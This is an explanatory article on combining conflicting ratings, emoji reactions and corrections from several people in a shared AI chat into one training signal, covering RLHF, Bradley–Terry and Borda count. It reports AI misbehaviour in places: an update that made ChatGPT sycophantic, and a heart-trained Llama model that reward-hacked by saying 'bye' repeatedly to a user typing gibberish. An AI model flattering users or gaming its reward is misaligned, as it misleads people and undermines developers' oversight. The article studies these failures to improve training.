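# Aggregating conflicting feedback from several participants in one conversation

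## One assistant, several people, one training signal

An AI assistant in a group chat answers several people at once, and they can disagree about whether the answer was good. One participant puts a heart on the reply, another gives it a thumbs-down, and a third writes back to correct it. Developers can use this feedback to train the assistant, but the usual training methods need a single verdict, either a number for the reply or a judgment that it was better than some other reply. Aggregating conflicting feedback means turning these reactions into one verdict by a procedure that someone can write down and defend.

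Economists and political theorists have studied a close relative of this problem for more than two centuries in their work on voting and social welfare, and much of what they found applies to chat feedback. One difference is that a group whose feedback trains an assistant also changes the answers strangers will get, whereas a committee that votes on a budget just gets that budget. Another is that voters usually see all the candidates, while people in a chat usually see one reply. Most research on training uses feedback from paid annotators who never meet or from people chatting alone, so it needs some adapting before it applies to five colleagues in one thread.

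### How preference training works

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training usually follows. It uses judgements of replies because most people find it easier to pick the better of two than to write an excellent one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

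The first step is to collect people's preferences. The assistant writes two replies to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply.

The developer uses these records to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a conversation and a reply and puts out one number. No one has told this network what the right number is, because the records hold only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, supplies the link between choices and numbers. Under it, the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

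$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two replies, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these figures, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

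Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices look as probable as it can make them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where φ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, *y*⁺ for the reply the person picked and *y*⁻ for the one they turned down. Every record pushes the score of the picked reply up and the score of the other one down. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model already gave to the person's choice. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and only about 0.05 once the picked reply leads by 3, so training spends its effort on comparisons that the model still gets wrong.

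The last stage changes the assistant. It writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. In symbols, with π for the assistant and π₀ for the version of it that entered this stage, the algorithm looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

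The second term penalizes the assistant for drifting away from its starting version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training tends to push the assistant toward odd text that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model stands in for the people during this stage, so its errors in predicting their judgements carry over to the assistant. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula.

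In either version there is some number or comparison that makes a reply more or less likely in future. That is the training signal.

### Where the single user comes in

The score *r* depends on the conversation and the reply, but not on who did the judging. If two people disagree about the same pair of replies, the dataset contains two contradictory records, and one scoring function has to fit both. As Yang and colleagues point out, the reward then represents what an average or aggregated user considers better. Supervised fine-tuning similarly uses one target answer for each conversation.

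This simplification is tolerable in a private chat, where the same person asks for the reply, uses it and rates it, and can tell the assistant if the average taste does not suit them. In a group, one participant may ask for the reply and another may rate it, and all of them have to live with it.

Chat data is also formatted for a single user. A standard chat template has a system role for the developer's standing instructions, a user role and an assistant role. When several people speak, software puts all their words into one user message and labels each person's words with their name. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a "native" format that would give each person a separate role. None of the interfaces they tested had one, so they used a single user message and tried three ways of marking who was speaking: the word "says", a colon after the name, and XML tags.

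They conclude that models have no explicit representation of who is who or of trade-offs between users. They infer this from the data format and the training objective, and it probably understates what models can do a little. Names remain in the text, where a capable model can read them, and on the paper's own benchmark the best models sort named requests quite accurately. But nothing in the standard objective ties a judgement to the person who made it, and that is enough to cause trouble in a group chat.

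### Shared assistants in 2025 and 2026

Several companies added assistants to group conversations in 2025. That summer, Continua, founded by former Google employee David Petrou, began offering a bot that people could add to their existing text threads and Discord chats, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*. In October, Microsoft added Groups, which supports up to 32 people, to its Copilot assistant, as THE Journal's *Microsoft Copilot Fall Update Introduces New Features* (2025) reported.

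OpenAI followed on November 13, 2025, with a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and announced a worldwide rollout a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes chats that up to twenty people could join through a link, with an assistant that decided when to respond based on the flow of the conversation. The assistant could also react to messages with emoji. It did not use anyone's personal memory or create new memories from the group.

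Even there, each reply counted against the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, and that person's subscription determined which models were available. Microsoft's workplace Copilot also ties each request to one user in Teams group chats, where its answers draw on the data of whoever sent the prompt.

Both consumer products are being withdrawn. Since July 9, 2026, no one has been able to create or join a ChatGPT group chat. Existing chats are read-only in the UK and still accept messages elsewhere while messaging remains available, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Microsoft is removing its version account by account from August 18, 2026, and group threads will not carry over, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. Both companies cite a simpler or more streamlined product. Neither mentions trouble with participants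 who disagreed, so the withdrawals are poor evidence of whether such trouble occurred. During the pilot, Axios had observed that most users up to then preferred to talk to an assistant alone.

Anthropic launched a newer product for workplaces, Claude Tag, in Slack on June 23, 2026. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, and anyone can pick up a task where a colleague left it. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) that 65% of its product team's code came from an internal version. According to its *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), an August 13 update changed how Claude decides whether to speak without being asked. A small classifier used to judge each message in isolation, but Claude now considers the whole channel's context, and any member can turn automatic replies off. Claude Tag remains in public beta and is available only in Slack, on Anthropic's Team and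 Enterprise plans.

The setting is more like a work channel than a group of friends planning a trip. The participants know each other and will keep working together. They may also have different ranks, which matters a good deal for whose feedback should count.

### What the feedback is for

Feedback in a shared conversation can inform three decisions: what the assistant says next, what it stores in shared memory, and what the developer trains on. These decisions differ in how many people they affect and how easily someone can undo them.

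Conflicting feedback is least serious when it affects only the next reply. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can steer a task in progress by replying in its thread. Anthropic gives the example of Jordan, who asks Claude for the state of a product launch, and a colleague, Sam, who partway through asks it to include some vendor quotes, which it does. Sam can take an instruction back only by writing another reply, because Claude isn't notified when a reply is deleted and keeps the version it has already read. If Jordan had objected to the quotes, Claude could have asked the two of them to settle it or produced the summary both ways. No one would have had to combine their feedback into a single number, and one more message would have been enough to correct a wrong guess.

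Feedback lasts longer when it is saved to shared memory. One member of a Slack channel can have Claude save an instruction to speak only when mentioned, and Anthropic notes that the instruction then applies to everyone's threads. But a memory can also record two conflicting opinions and who holds each. This keeps the disagreement visible, and someone can revise the entry later.

Training affects people who were never in the conversation, and no participant can reverse it by typing a correction. Ordinary training also requires combining the participants' opinions into one signal. Axios reported that OpenAI and Continua could train future models on group conversations, and that both promised to strip out identifying data first. That promise concerns conversations in general, but it bears on ratings too. As reported, it would allow a company either to delete the names entirely or to replace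 each one with a stable code. Deleting them would leave pooled feedback with no record of who gave what, while a code would hide the names and still keep each person's judgements separate.

A developer can also avoid combining the participants' verdicts by supplying its own standard. Anthropic grades Claude's choices about when to speak up unprompted against a rubric that covers how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it and whether some person is better placed to answer. That seems workable for deciding when to interrupt, but it would help much less in deciding which of two drafts a team ought to prefer. Claude Tag also has a command that opens a feedback form, which Anthropic says goes to the team that builds the product, so a complaint can reach human readers without becoming a score.

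The launch announcements for ChatGPT group chats and Claude Tag do not describe what happens to ratings when participants disagree. It is therefore unclear whether any company already trains on conflicting feedback from people in the same live conversation.

### The problem stated formally

Take a conversation *x* with *n* participants, and *m* candidate replies *y*₁ to *y*ₘ that the assistant sent or could have sent. Put the feedback in a table *F* with a row for each participant and a column for each reply. The cell *f*ᵢⱼ holds whatever participant *i* gave reply *j*, or nothing. An aggregation rule *A* turns the table into one score per reply:

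$$A(x, F) = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_m)$$

The score *s*ⱼ is then the training signal for reply *y*ⱼ. A rule that only ranks the replies also works, because a developer can split the ranking into pairs and train on those.

Most of the cells in *F* will be empty. On an annotation project, a developer can pay people to fill them. In a live chat, the assistant normally sends one reply, which leaves *m* − 1 columns blank, and many participants will not react even to the reply they saw. Their silence could mean agreement, indifference, or absence. A rule can skip the blanks, count them as neutral, or fill them with predictions, in which case it is partly aggregating guesses about people. A personalized reward model makes such predictions for a specific person. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for drafting statements that a group can endorse, relies on them.

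Yang and colleagues give a formal version of the shared assistant's choice that looks similar but starts further along. Their assistant picks the action *a* that solves

$$\max_{a}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ being permitted}$$

*U*ᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that user's weight, zero or more. The constraint covers rules about authority and about who may see which information. In the full version, each *U*ᵢ can also depend on the user's private context and authority. The formula requires a known number for each person's satisfaction, on a scale that allows addition across people, and weights that are set separately. These inputs are the difficult part of using feedback, because a heart from one colleague and a correction from another provide neither the numbers nor the weights. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues fix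 the satisfaction measures, weights and constraints in advance, and they leave general preference aggregation to future work. A weighted sum is also only one possible rule, and several alternatives do not add up satisfaction.

### Five colleagues and three replies

Suppose five colleagues share an assistant in a work channel. A product launch is delayed, and they ask the assistant to write a notice to customers. It could send any of three replies. Reply X gives the new date with a short apology. Reply Y gives only the new date. Reply Z fully explains what went wrong, then gives the new date.

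Ruth and Omar want the notice short, though not curt. Ingrid, Paul and Lena think customers deserve the explanation. If someone sat all five down with the three drafts, they would rank them like this:

| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Omar | X | Y | Z |
| Ingrid, Paul, Lena | Z | X | Y |

All five rank X above Y. They disagree about Z, which three rank first and two rank last.

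No one in a live channel would sit them down, of course. The assistant would send one draft, say X, and wait. Ruth might add a heart. Ingrid might give it a thumbs-down, and Paul might write "say what actually happened". Omar and Lena might carry on with their work. The developer would then have this:

| | X (sent) | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | heart | | |
| Omar | | | |
| Ingrid | thumbs-down | | |
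| Paul | "say what actually happened" | | |
| Lena | | | |

Only three of the fifteen cells contain an entry. Ingrid's thumbs-down doesn't show that she would have liked Y even less. Omar and Lena both stayed silent, so their feedback doesn't show that Omar ranked X first and Lena did not. Only Paul's correction indicates a preference for a reply that the assistant never sent.

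## What a rating, an emoji reaction and a correction each say

The heart, the thumbs-down and the written correction in that table measure different things. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates the reply as a whole, a heart shows that something about the moment pleased someone, and a correction describes a reply the person would have preferred. A developer has to convert all of them into numbers or comparisons before any aggregation rule can combine them, and the conversion method can determine whether the group appears to have liked the reply.

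### Ratings

When people rate a reply, they answer a question set by the interface, on a scale it provides. ChatGPT's scale has two points, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Because the rating covers the whole reply, a thumbs-down on a customer notice doesn't show whether the date was wrong or the tone was curt. It also doesn't show what the person wanted instead. One person's thumbs-up may mean "adequate" and another's "excellent", but the data doesn't distinguish them.

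The missing alternative is a technical problem, since the Bradley–Terry model needs two replies to the same conversation. The usual workaround is to treat each rating as a yes-or-no label and train the reward model to predict it. With *z* = 1 for a thumbs-up and *z* = 0 for a thumbs-down, the model pays this penalty on each rating:

$$-z \log \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)$$

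Each score now corresponds to a probability of approval, with 0 meaning 50%. Adding ten points to every score would therefore mean predicting that nearly everyone likes everything, whereas under Bradley–Terry it made no difference.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested at Meta how much accuracy this workaround loses. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging but probably a best case, because every label came from an annotator who had seen two replies to the same prompt. Someone who taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down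 in a live chat is comparing the reply with whatever they had hoped for, and their rating may also reflect an earlier reply or the conversation as a whole.

Ratings do track something that matters to people. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day feedback with whether they were still active in the second week. After controlling for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, they found that a share of thumbs-up ten percentage points higher went with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. But people who like chatbots presumably give more thumbs-up and also come back more often, so this doesn't show that better-rated replies made users stay.

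In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. Live tests before the launch missed the problem, partly because they also relied on what users liked. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. In a group, a reply that agrees with the person rating it may also side against another participant.

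### Emoji reactions, and Meta's experiment with hearts

Emoji reactions let people choose a feeling instead of a grade, but most of the time people don't react. Some emoji don't indicate approval or disapproval. In a work channel, a pair of eyes usually means "I'm looking at this", and a check mark may mean that someone has dealt with it. A developer therefore has to decide which emoji count as approval.

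Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction because it was clearly positive, available in large numbers, and more strongly linked to retention than the thumbs-up. Ten percentage points more hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. Users of Meta's chatbot could add a heart by pressing and holding a message. They did so for about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end the chat.

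The team built a training set of one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. At the natural rate, only about a thousand examples would have had hearts, so the team raised the share to 10% to give the reward model more hearts to learn from.

The label 0 covers people who disliked the reply, people who liked it and moved on, and people who never use reactions. This matters more because people don't give hearts evenly to everything they like, so the reward model partly learned which situations prompt people to use hearts.

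The reward model predicted hearts well. It scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts, and those scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often people gave hearts in live tests. But the model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it marked down proper refusals because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. The team concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

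They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For all three, training put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, both from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned real users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
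|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million replies, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is much more certain than the smaller one, whose 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because Meta assigned users to versions but calculated it as if every prompt were independent, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

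The replies became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length stayed within about 2% of the original. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The reward model learned this association and scored farewells higher, so the assistant produced more of them. In one conversation, the version with the largest weight kept wishing a user well and saying "bye" while the user typed gibberish. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way that its designers didn't intend.

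According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety were maintained. That seems overstated for the version with the largest weight, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. The version with the smaller weight lost about 4%, which the team considered a reasonable trade-off.

I expect hearts to be even less informative about a launch notice, given the conversations they came from. Hearts would also be rare. If an assistant posted 50 replies a week in a five-person channel and each colleague gave hearts at Meta's rate, it would receive about 13 a year. Colleagues may react much more often than lone users do because other people see their reactions, but those reactions would then be partly messages to the other people.

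### What a correction adds

A correction identifies what is wrong and often how to fix it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each of these helps. They had one model plant a single error in good answers to hard, mostly technical questions, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Another model then tried to repair the answer, either with no feedback or after being told only that the answer was wrong, what was wrong, or how to fix it.

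| What the repairing model received | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3-8B fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "It's wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The fault | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The remedy | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down means roughly "it's wrong." The smaller model gained about 10 percentage points from being told this, and more than 30 from being told how to fix the error. The stronger model had less to gain because it found most of the errors unaided. However, these errors had a definite fix. A model can't discover by checking its work that Paul wants an explanation and Ruth doesn't, so a correction may help more on matters of taste than the table suggests.

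Real corrections are often vaguer. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about how they deal with poor replies. Many repeated the request or asked for something like a better "flow", and several found it hard to explain why a reply was wrong. Others started a new chat or fixed the text themselves. Some of the five inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

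Estimates of how often people correct an assistant vary widely. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second turns and in nearly every turn from the fifth onward. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information, which don't necessarily mean the user was judging the last reply.

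### How a correction becomes training data

Developers have several ways to turn a sentence like "say what actually happened" into a training signal, and they preserve different amounts of it.

The simplest is to convert the message into a grade. Peng and colleagues used four levels: rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They discarded messages that fit none of them, which left 186,000 examples. Their reward model estimates the chance that a reply reaches each successive level, and its score is

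$$R = 1 + P(\text{above } 1) + P(\text{above } 2) + P(\text{above } 3)$$

If those chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Training uses only the order of the levels, but the final score treats the steps between them as equal. The model matched or beat conventional reward models on several benchmarks, so these grades contain usable information. But the conversion loses the most useful part of a correction, which is what the person wanted changed. Paul's request for an explanation would become a 2, the same as a complaint about a spelling mistake.

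A second method has a model rewrite the reply to satisfy the correction, then trains the assistant to prefer the rewrite to the original. This provides the pair of replies that preference training needs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a human study in which a Llama model trained this way beat the untrained version in 72.6% of comparisons. It also did better than a model trained on rewrites made without using the user's next message.

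Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They show the model the user's follow-up message and ask, for each word of the original reply, whether the model would now be more or less likely to write it. With *o* for the follow-up and *y*ᵢ for the *i*-th token (a word or part of one), the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

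In their example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the assistant answers YES but adds a clause, and the user complains. Suppose the first word of that clause had a 50% chance before the complaint and a 5% chance after it. Its signal would be log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training would make the word less likely. A word whose probability hadn't changed would get a signal of 0. A thumbs-down would penalize the whole reply, including the correct YES.

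Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 ordinary chat logs from WildChat, which earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The model improved modestly on all five measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it improved on AlpacaEval, a general test of reply quality, and on instruction-following, but its score on hard math and coding questions fell by 0.6 points.

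### Is the signal too noisy?

Liu and colleagues doubted that corrections add much to training. They took conversations in which a user had given negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again, with and without the feedback. A reward model then compared the new replies. It preferred the reply written with the feedback only 48% of the time even when it was given the feedback too, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

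Next they trained two 7-billion-parameter models on such rewrites, using 20,000 conversations for each run. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn problems, models trained on rewrites that used feedback scored higher than models trained on rewrites from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, the feedback-trained models scored lower in all four, in one case 31.8 against 51.7. The team also tried using only the direction of the feedback, rewarding praised replies and penalizing criticized ones, but Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the conversations.

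Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the evaluation was at fault. In 1,000 real cases, seeing the feedback raised the stronger model's rate of resolving complaints from 70% to 89%, and the weaker model's from 26% to 53%. When only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong AI judge preferred that version in just 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. The judge seems to have missed substantive corrections and rewarded polish instead.

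I find this reply persuasive about automated judges but less so about training. Its tests involve repairing a single answer, not changing the assistant's habits, and human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a real complaint had been resolved. The paper's filter also classed only 47.9% of real feedback as something that should apply to every future user with the same question. In a typical case from the other half, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. This helps with the next reply, but an assistant that learned from it might start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest for WildBench that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

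A correction can be excellent evidence of what one person wanted but poor evidence of what the assistant should do for everyone. In a shared chat, this problem arises within the conversation itself, because the assistant is also responding to the other participants.

Praise and ordinary politeness can both mislead a model. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request, apparently to encourage it to continue. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models learn each night from the attempts that simulated users seemed to have approved. In one shopping experiment, three of five models collapsed after the first night. They had learned from shoppers who thanked them warmly for trying and then left with nothing. A revised reader that first checked for a clear verdict cut such misreadings from 15.8% to 1.0%.

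On a customer-service task, even reading the feedback accurately didn't help. Customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether their request had gone through, so they sincerely thanked the assistant for failures, and 80% of the conversations selected for training had failed. The users were simulated and the models tiny, so the collapse may not carry over to larger systems, but feedback should still be limited by what the person giving it knows. Ruth can judge whether an apology sounds right, but she may not know whether the new launch date is correct, which is one reason to weight factual corrections by reliability.

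### What changes when several people share the chat

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations between one person and one assistant, where feedback at least has an obvious recipient. In a group, a heart on the launch notice might be for the wording, for the news that there is finally a date, or for Omar, who thought to ask for the notice. A thumbs-down might be for the delay. The record contains only the message, the emoji and the name of the person who reacted, so it doesn't show which of these they meant.

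Corrections have a similar problem. "No, we agreed on Friday" could be aimed at the assistant or at a colleague. A correction may also revise the request. If Ruth asked for a short notice and got one, and Paul then asks for an explanation, he is disagreeing with Ruth more than pointing out a fault in the reply. A method that learns from the next message would need information about who wrote it and to whom. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their signal almost vanished when the next message was unrelated, such as a multiplication question after a draft email. That should help when the subject changes, but much less when a colleague comments on the same subject.

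They also reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behavior to match. This suggests that an assistant trained on Ruth's and Paul's conflicting messages as if one user had written them all might drift toward whichever of them had spoken most recently.

Participants can also see one another's reactions before they add their own. Lena might copy Ruth's heart because Ruth knows the customers better, or because disagreeing in front of everyone is awkward. Copying makes several reactions worth less than their number suggests. If *n* reactions are equally informative and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as this many independent ones:

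$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five reactions with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some correlation is harmless because people also agree when a reply is good, but you can't tell from a count of hearts whether they agreed for that reason or copied each other. A participant who sees two hearts may instead feel no need to add a third.

Users in these studies gave feedback alone, so the studies don't show how strongly colleagues conform when they rate an assistant together. A developer could test this by hiding existing reactions from a random half of participants until they had given their own, then comparing how often each half agreed with the first person to react.

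### Silence and frequent raters

Silence is the most common response, and *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what it can hide. The study asked 1,058 people to chat with an assistant and privately write down what they thought of its replies. The private notes showed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but the messages in the same conversations showed only 450. Most satisfaction also went unstated. About 72% of the private reactions were plainly positive, whereas Peng and colleagues found explicit praise in only 1% of WildChat follow-ups. The two groups of users differ, and asking for notes may have sharpened people's opinions, but the gap is very large.

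A model's guesses may not be a good substitute for missing reactions. When Jin and colleagues asked three leading models to guess people's reactions, the guesses averaged 2.54 on a five-point scale of similarity to what people had actually written. The models had the conversation so far and, where there was one, the user's next message. In a group, they would often have less information, because the silent person may never have written anything.

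In a group, people may also stay silent out of deference. Omar may dislike the reply but leave the matter to Ingrid, who is senior to him or responsible for the launch. Read receipts can help rule out that he missed the reply, but they can't show whether he agreed with it or was deferring to her. The private notes in *ThoughtTrace* came from people with no colleagues to defer to, so the gap between what people think and what they type could well be wider in a work channel.

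Even without any deference, some people react more than others. If Ruth reacts to half the replies and Omar to one in twenty, a hundred replies produce fifty reactions from Ruth and five from Omar. Training on all of them equally unintentionally gives Ruth ten times Omar's influence. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of the same size and found that the one drawing on ten times as many users consistently produced the better reward model. A developer can't add users to a five-person channel, but can stop one person's habits from dominating, for example by averaging each participant's feedback before combining it across participants.

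### One reply, five participants

Suppose the assistant posted Reply X (the new date with a short apology), Ruth reacted with a heart within a minute, Ingrid gave a thumbs-down a little later, and Paul then posted his correction.

| Participant | Feedback | Reasonable to infer | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | heart | Something about the reply or its news pleased her | Whether it was the brevity, the apology or the date |
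| Ingrid | thumbs-down | Something displeased her | Whether it was the reply or the delay, and what would have been better |
| Paul | correction | He wants the notice to explain the cause | How much detail he wants, and whether he would accept X without it |
| Omar | none | Very little | Whether he saw the reply, and what he thought of it |
| Lena | none | Very little | The same, and whether Ruth's heart put her off objecting |

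Suppose a developer counts the heart as +1 and the thumbs-down and the correction as −1 each. The reply looks like a failure, at −1, if silence counts as 0, but like a success, at +1, if silence counts as assent worth +1. Meta's labeling for hearts would make Ruth's feedback a 1 and everyone else's a 0, so Ingrid's thumbs-down would count the same as Omar's silence.

Omar favored X and Lena favored the full explanation in Z, so any rule that gives their silences the same value is wrong about at least one of them.

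With Paul's correction, the developer could instead have a model rewrite the notice with an explanation and train the assistant to prefer the rewrite to X. The rewrite would resemble Reply Z, which Ingrid and Lena also prefer, so the training would match the majority's preference, but only by luck, because the correction came from one person. If Ruth had instead written to ask the assistant to keep such notices short, the same method would have trained it toward what two of the five wanted.

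## What ordinary preference training does with pooled disagreement

Instead of relying on Paul's correction, a developer could ask all five colleagues to compare the drafts and put their answers into one dataset without names. Training on that dataset would apply a voting rule, even though nobody had chosen one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that under certain conditions a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, which scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine-learning systems combine people's preferences implicitly like this, often without anyone examining the values built into the rule.

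For the launch notice, Borda count picks Reply X, which gives the new date with a short apology, although three of the five colleagues rank the full explanation first.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda count

The theorem has two main conditions. People must compare every pair of replies equally often, and the reward model must be able to give each reply any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

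Let *N* be the number of comparisons for each pair and *w*ⱼₖ the number of times people preferred reply *j* to reply *k*. In these terms, training chooses the scores *s* that maximize

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{j \neq k} w_{jk} \log \sigma(s_j - s_k)$$

Raising *s*ⱼ makes *j*'s wins more probable and its losses less so. Adding up both effects gives the slope:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = \sum_{k \neq j} \big[\, w_{jk} - N\,\sigma(s_j - s_k) \,\big]$$

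At the best fit this slope is zero for every reply. With *W*ⱼ for the total number of comparisons that *j* won, that means

$$W_j = N \sum_{k \neq j} \sigma(s_j - s_k)$$

The left side is a reply's number of wins in the data, and the right side is the number the model predicts. The model can therefore be wrong about individual pairs, as long as its errors cancel out for each reply.

We can add *N*/2 to both sides, as if each reply were also compared with itself *N* times and won half of those comparisons. The right side then becomes *N* times the sum of σ(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₖ) over all the replies. This is the same function of *s*ⱼ for every reply, and it increases with *s*ⱼ, so a reply with more wins must have a higher score.

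Sometimes no best fit exists. If X and Y were the only replies and all five colleagues preferred X, the fit would keep improving as the gap between the scores grew. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this with a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds another term that rises with *s*ⱼ, so the order stays the same.

The equation for win totals is much older than language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that the data came from a Bradley–Terry model. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it still holds when people want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the result also covers direct preference optimization, which, with enough data, raises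 and lowers the probabilities of replies in Borda order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. They gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their number, but options above 0.8 were worth twice their number in half the judgements and zero in the other half. These controversial options had the highest average value. Borda count puts them near the middle, and the fitted scores followed Borda count closely.

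They also looked at real annotations from Anthropic, in which some comparisons recorded the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. Pooling the data produced a compromise that matched neither set of instructions. Other ways of averaging might have produced a similar compromise, so this is better evidence about pooling than about Borda count in particular.

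### The five colleagues' votes

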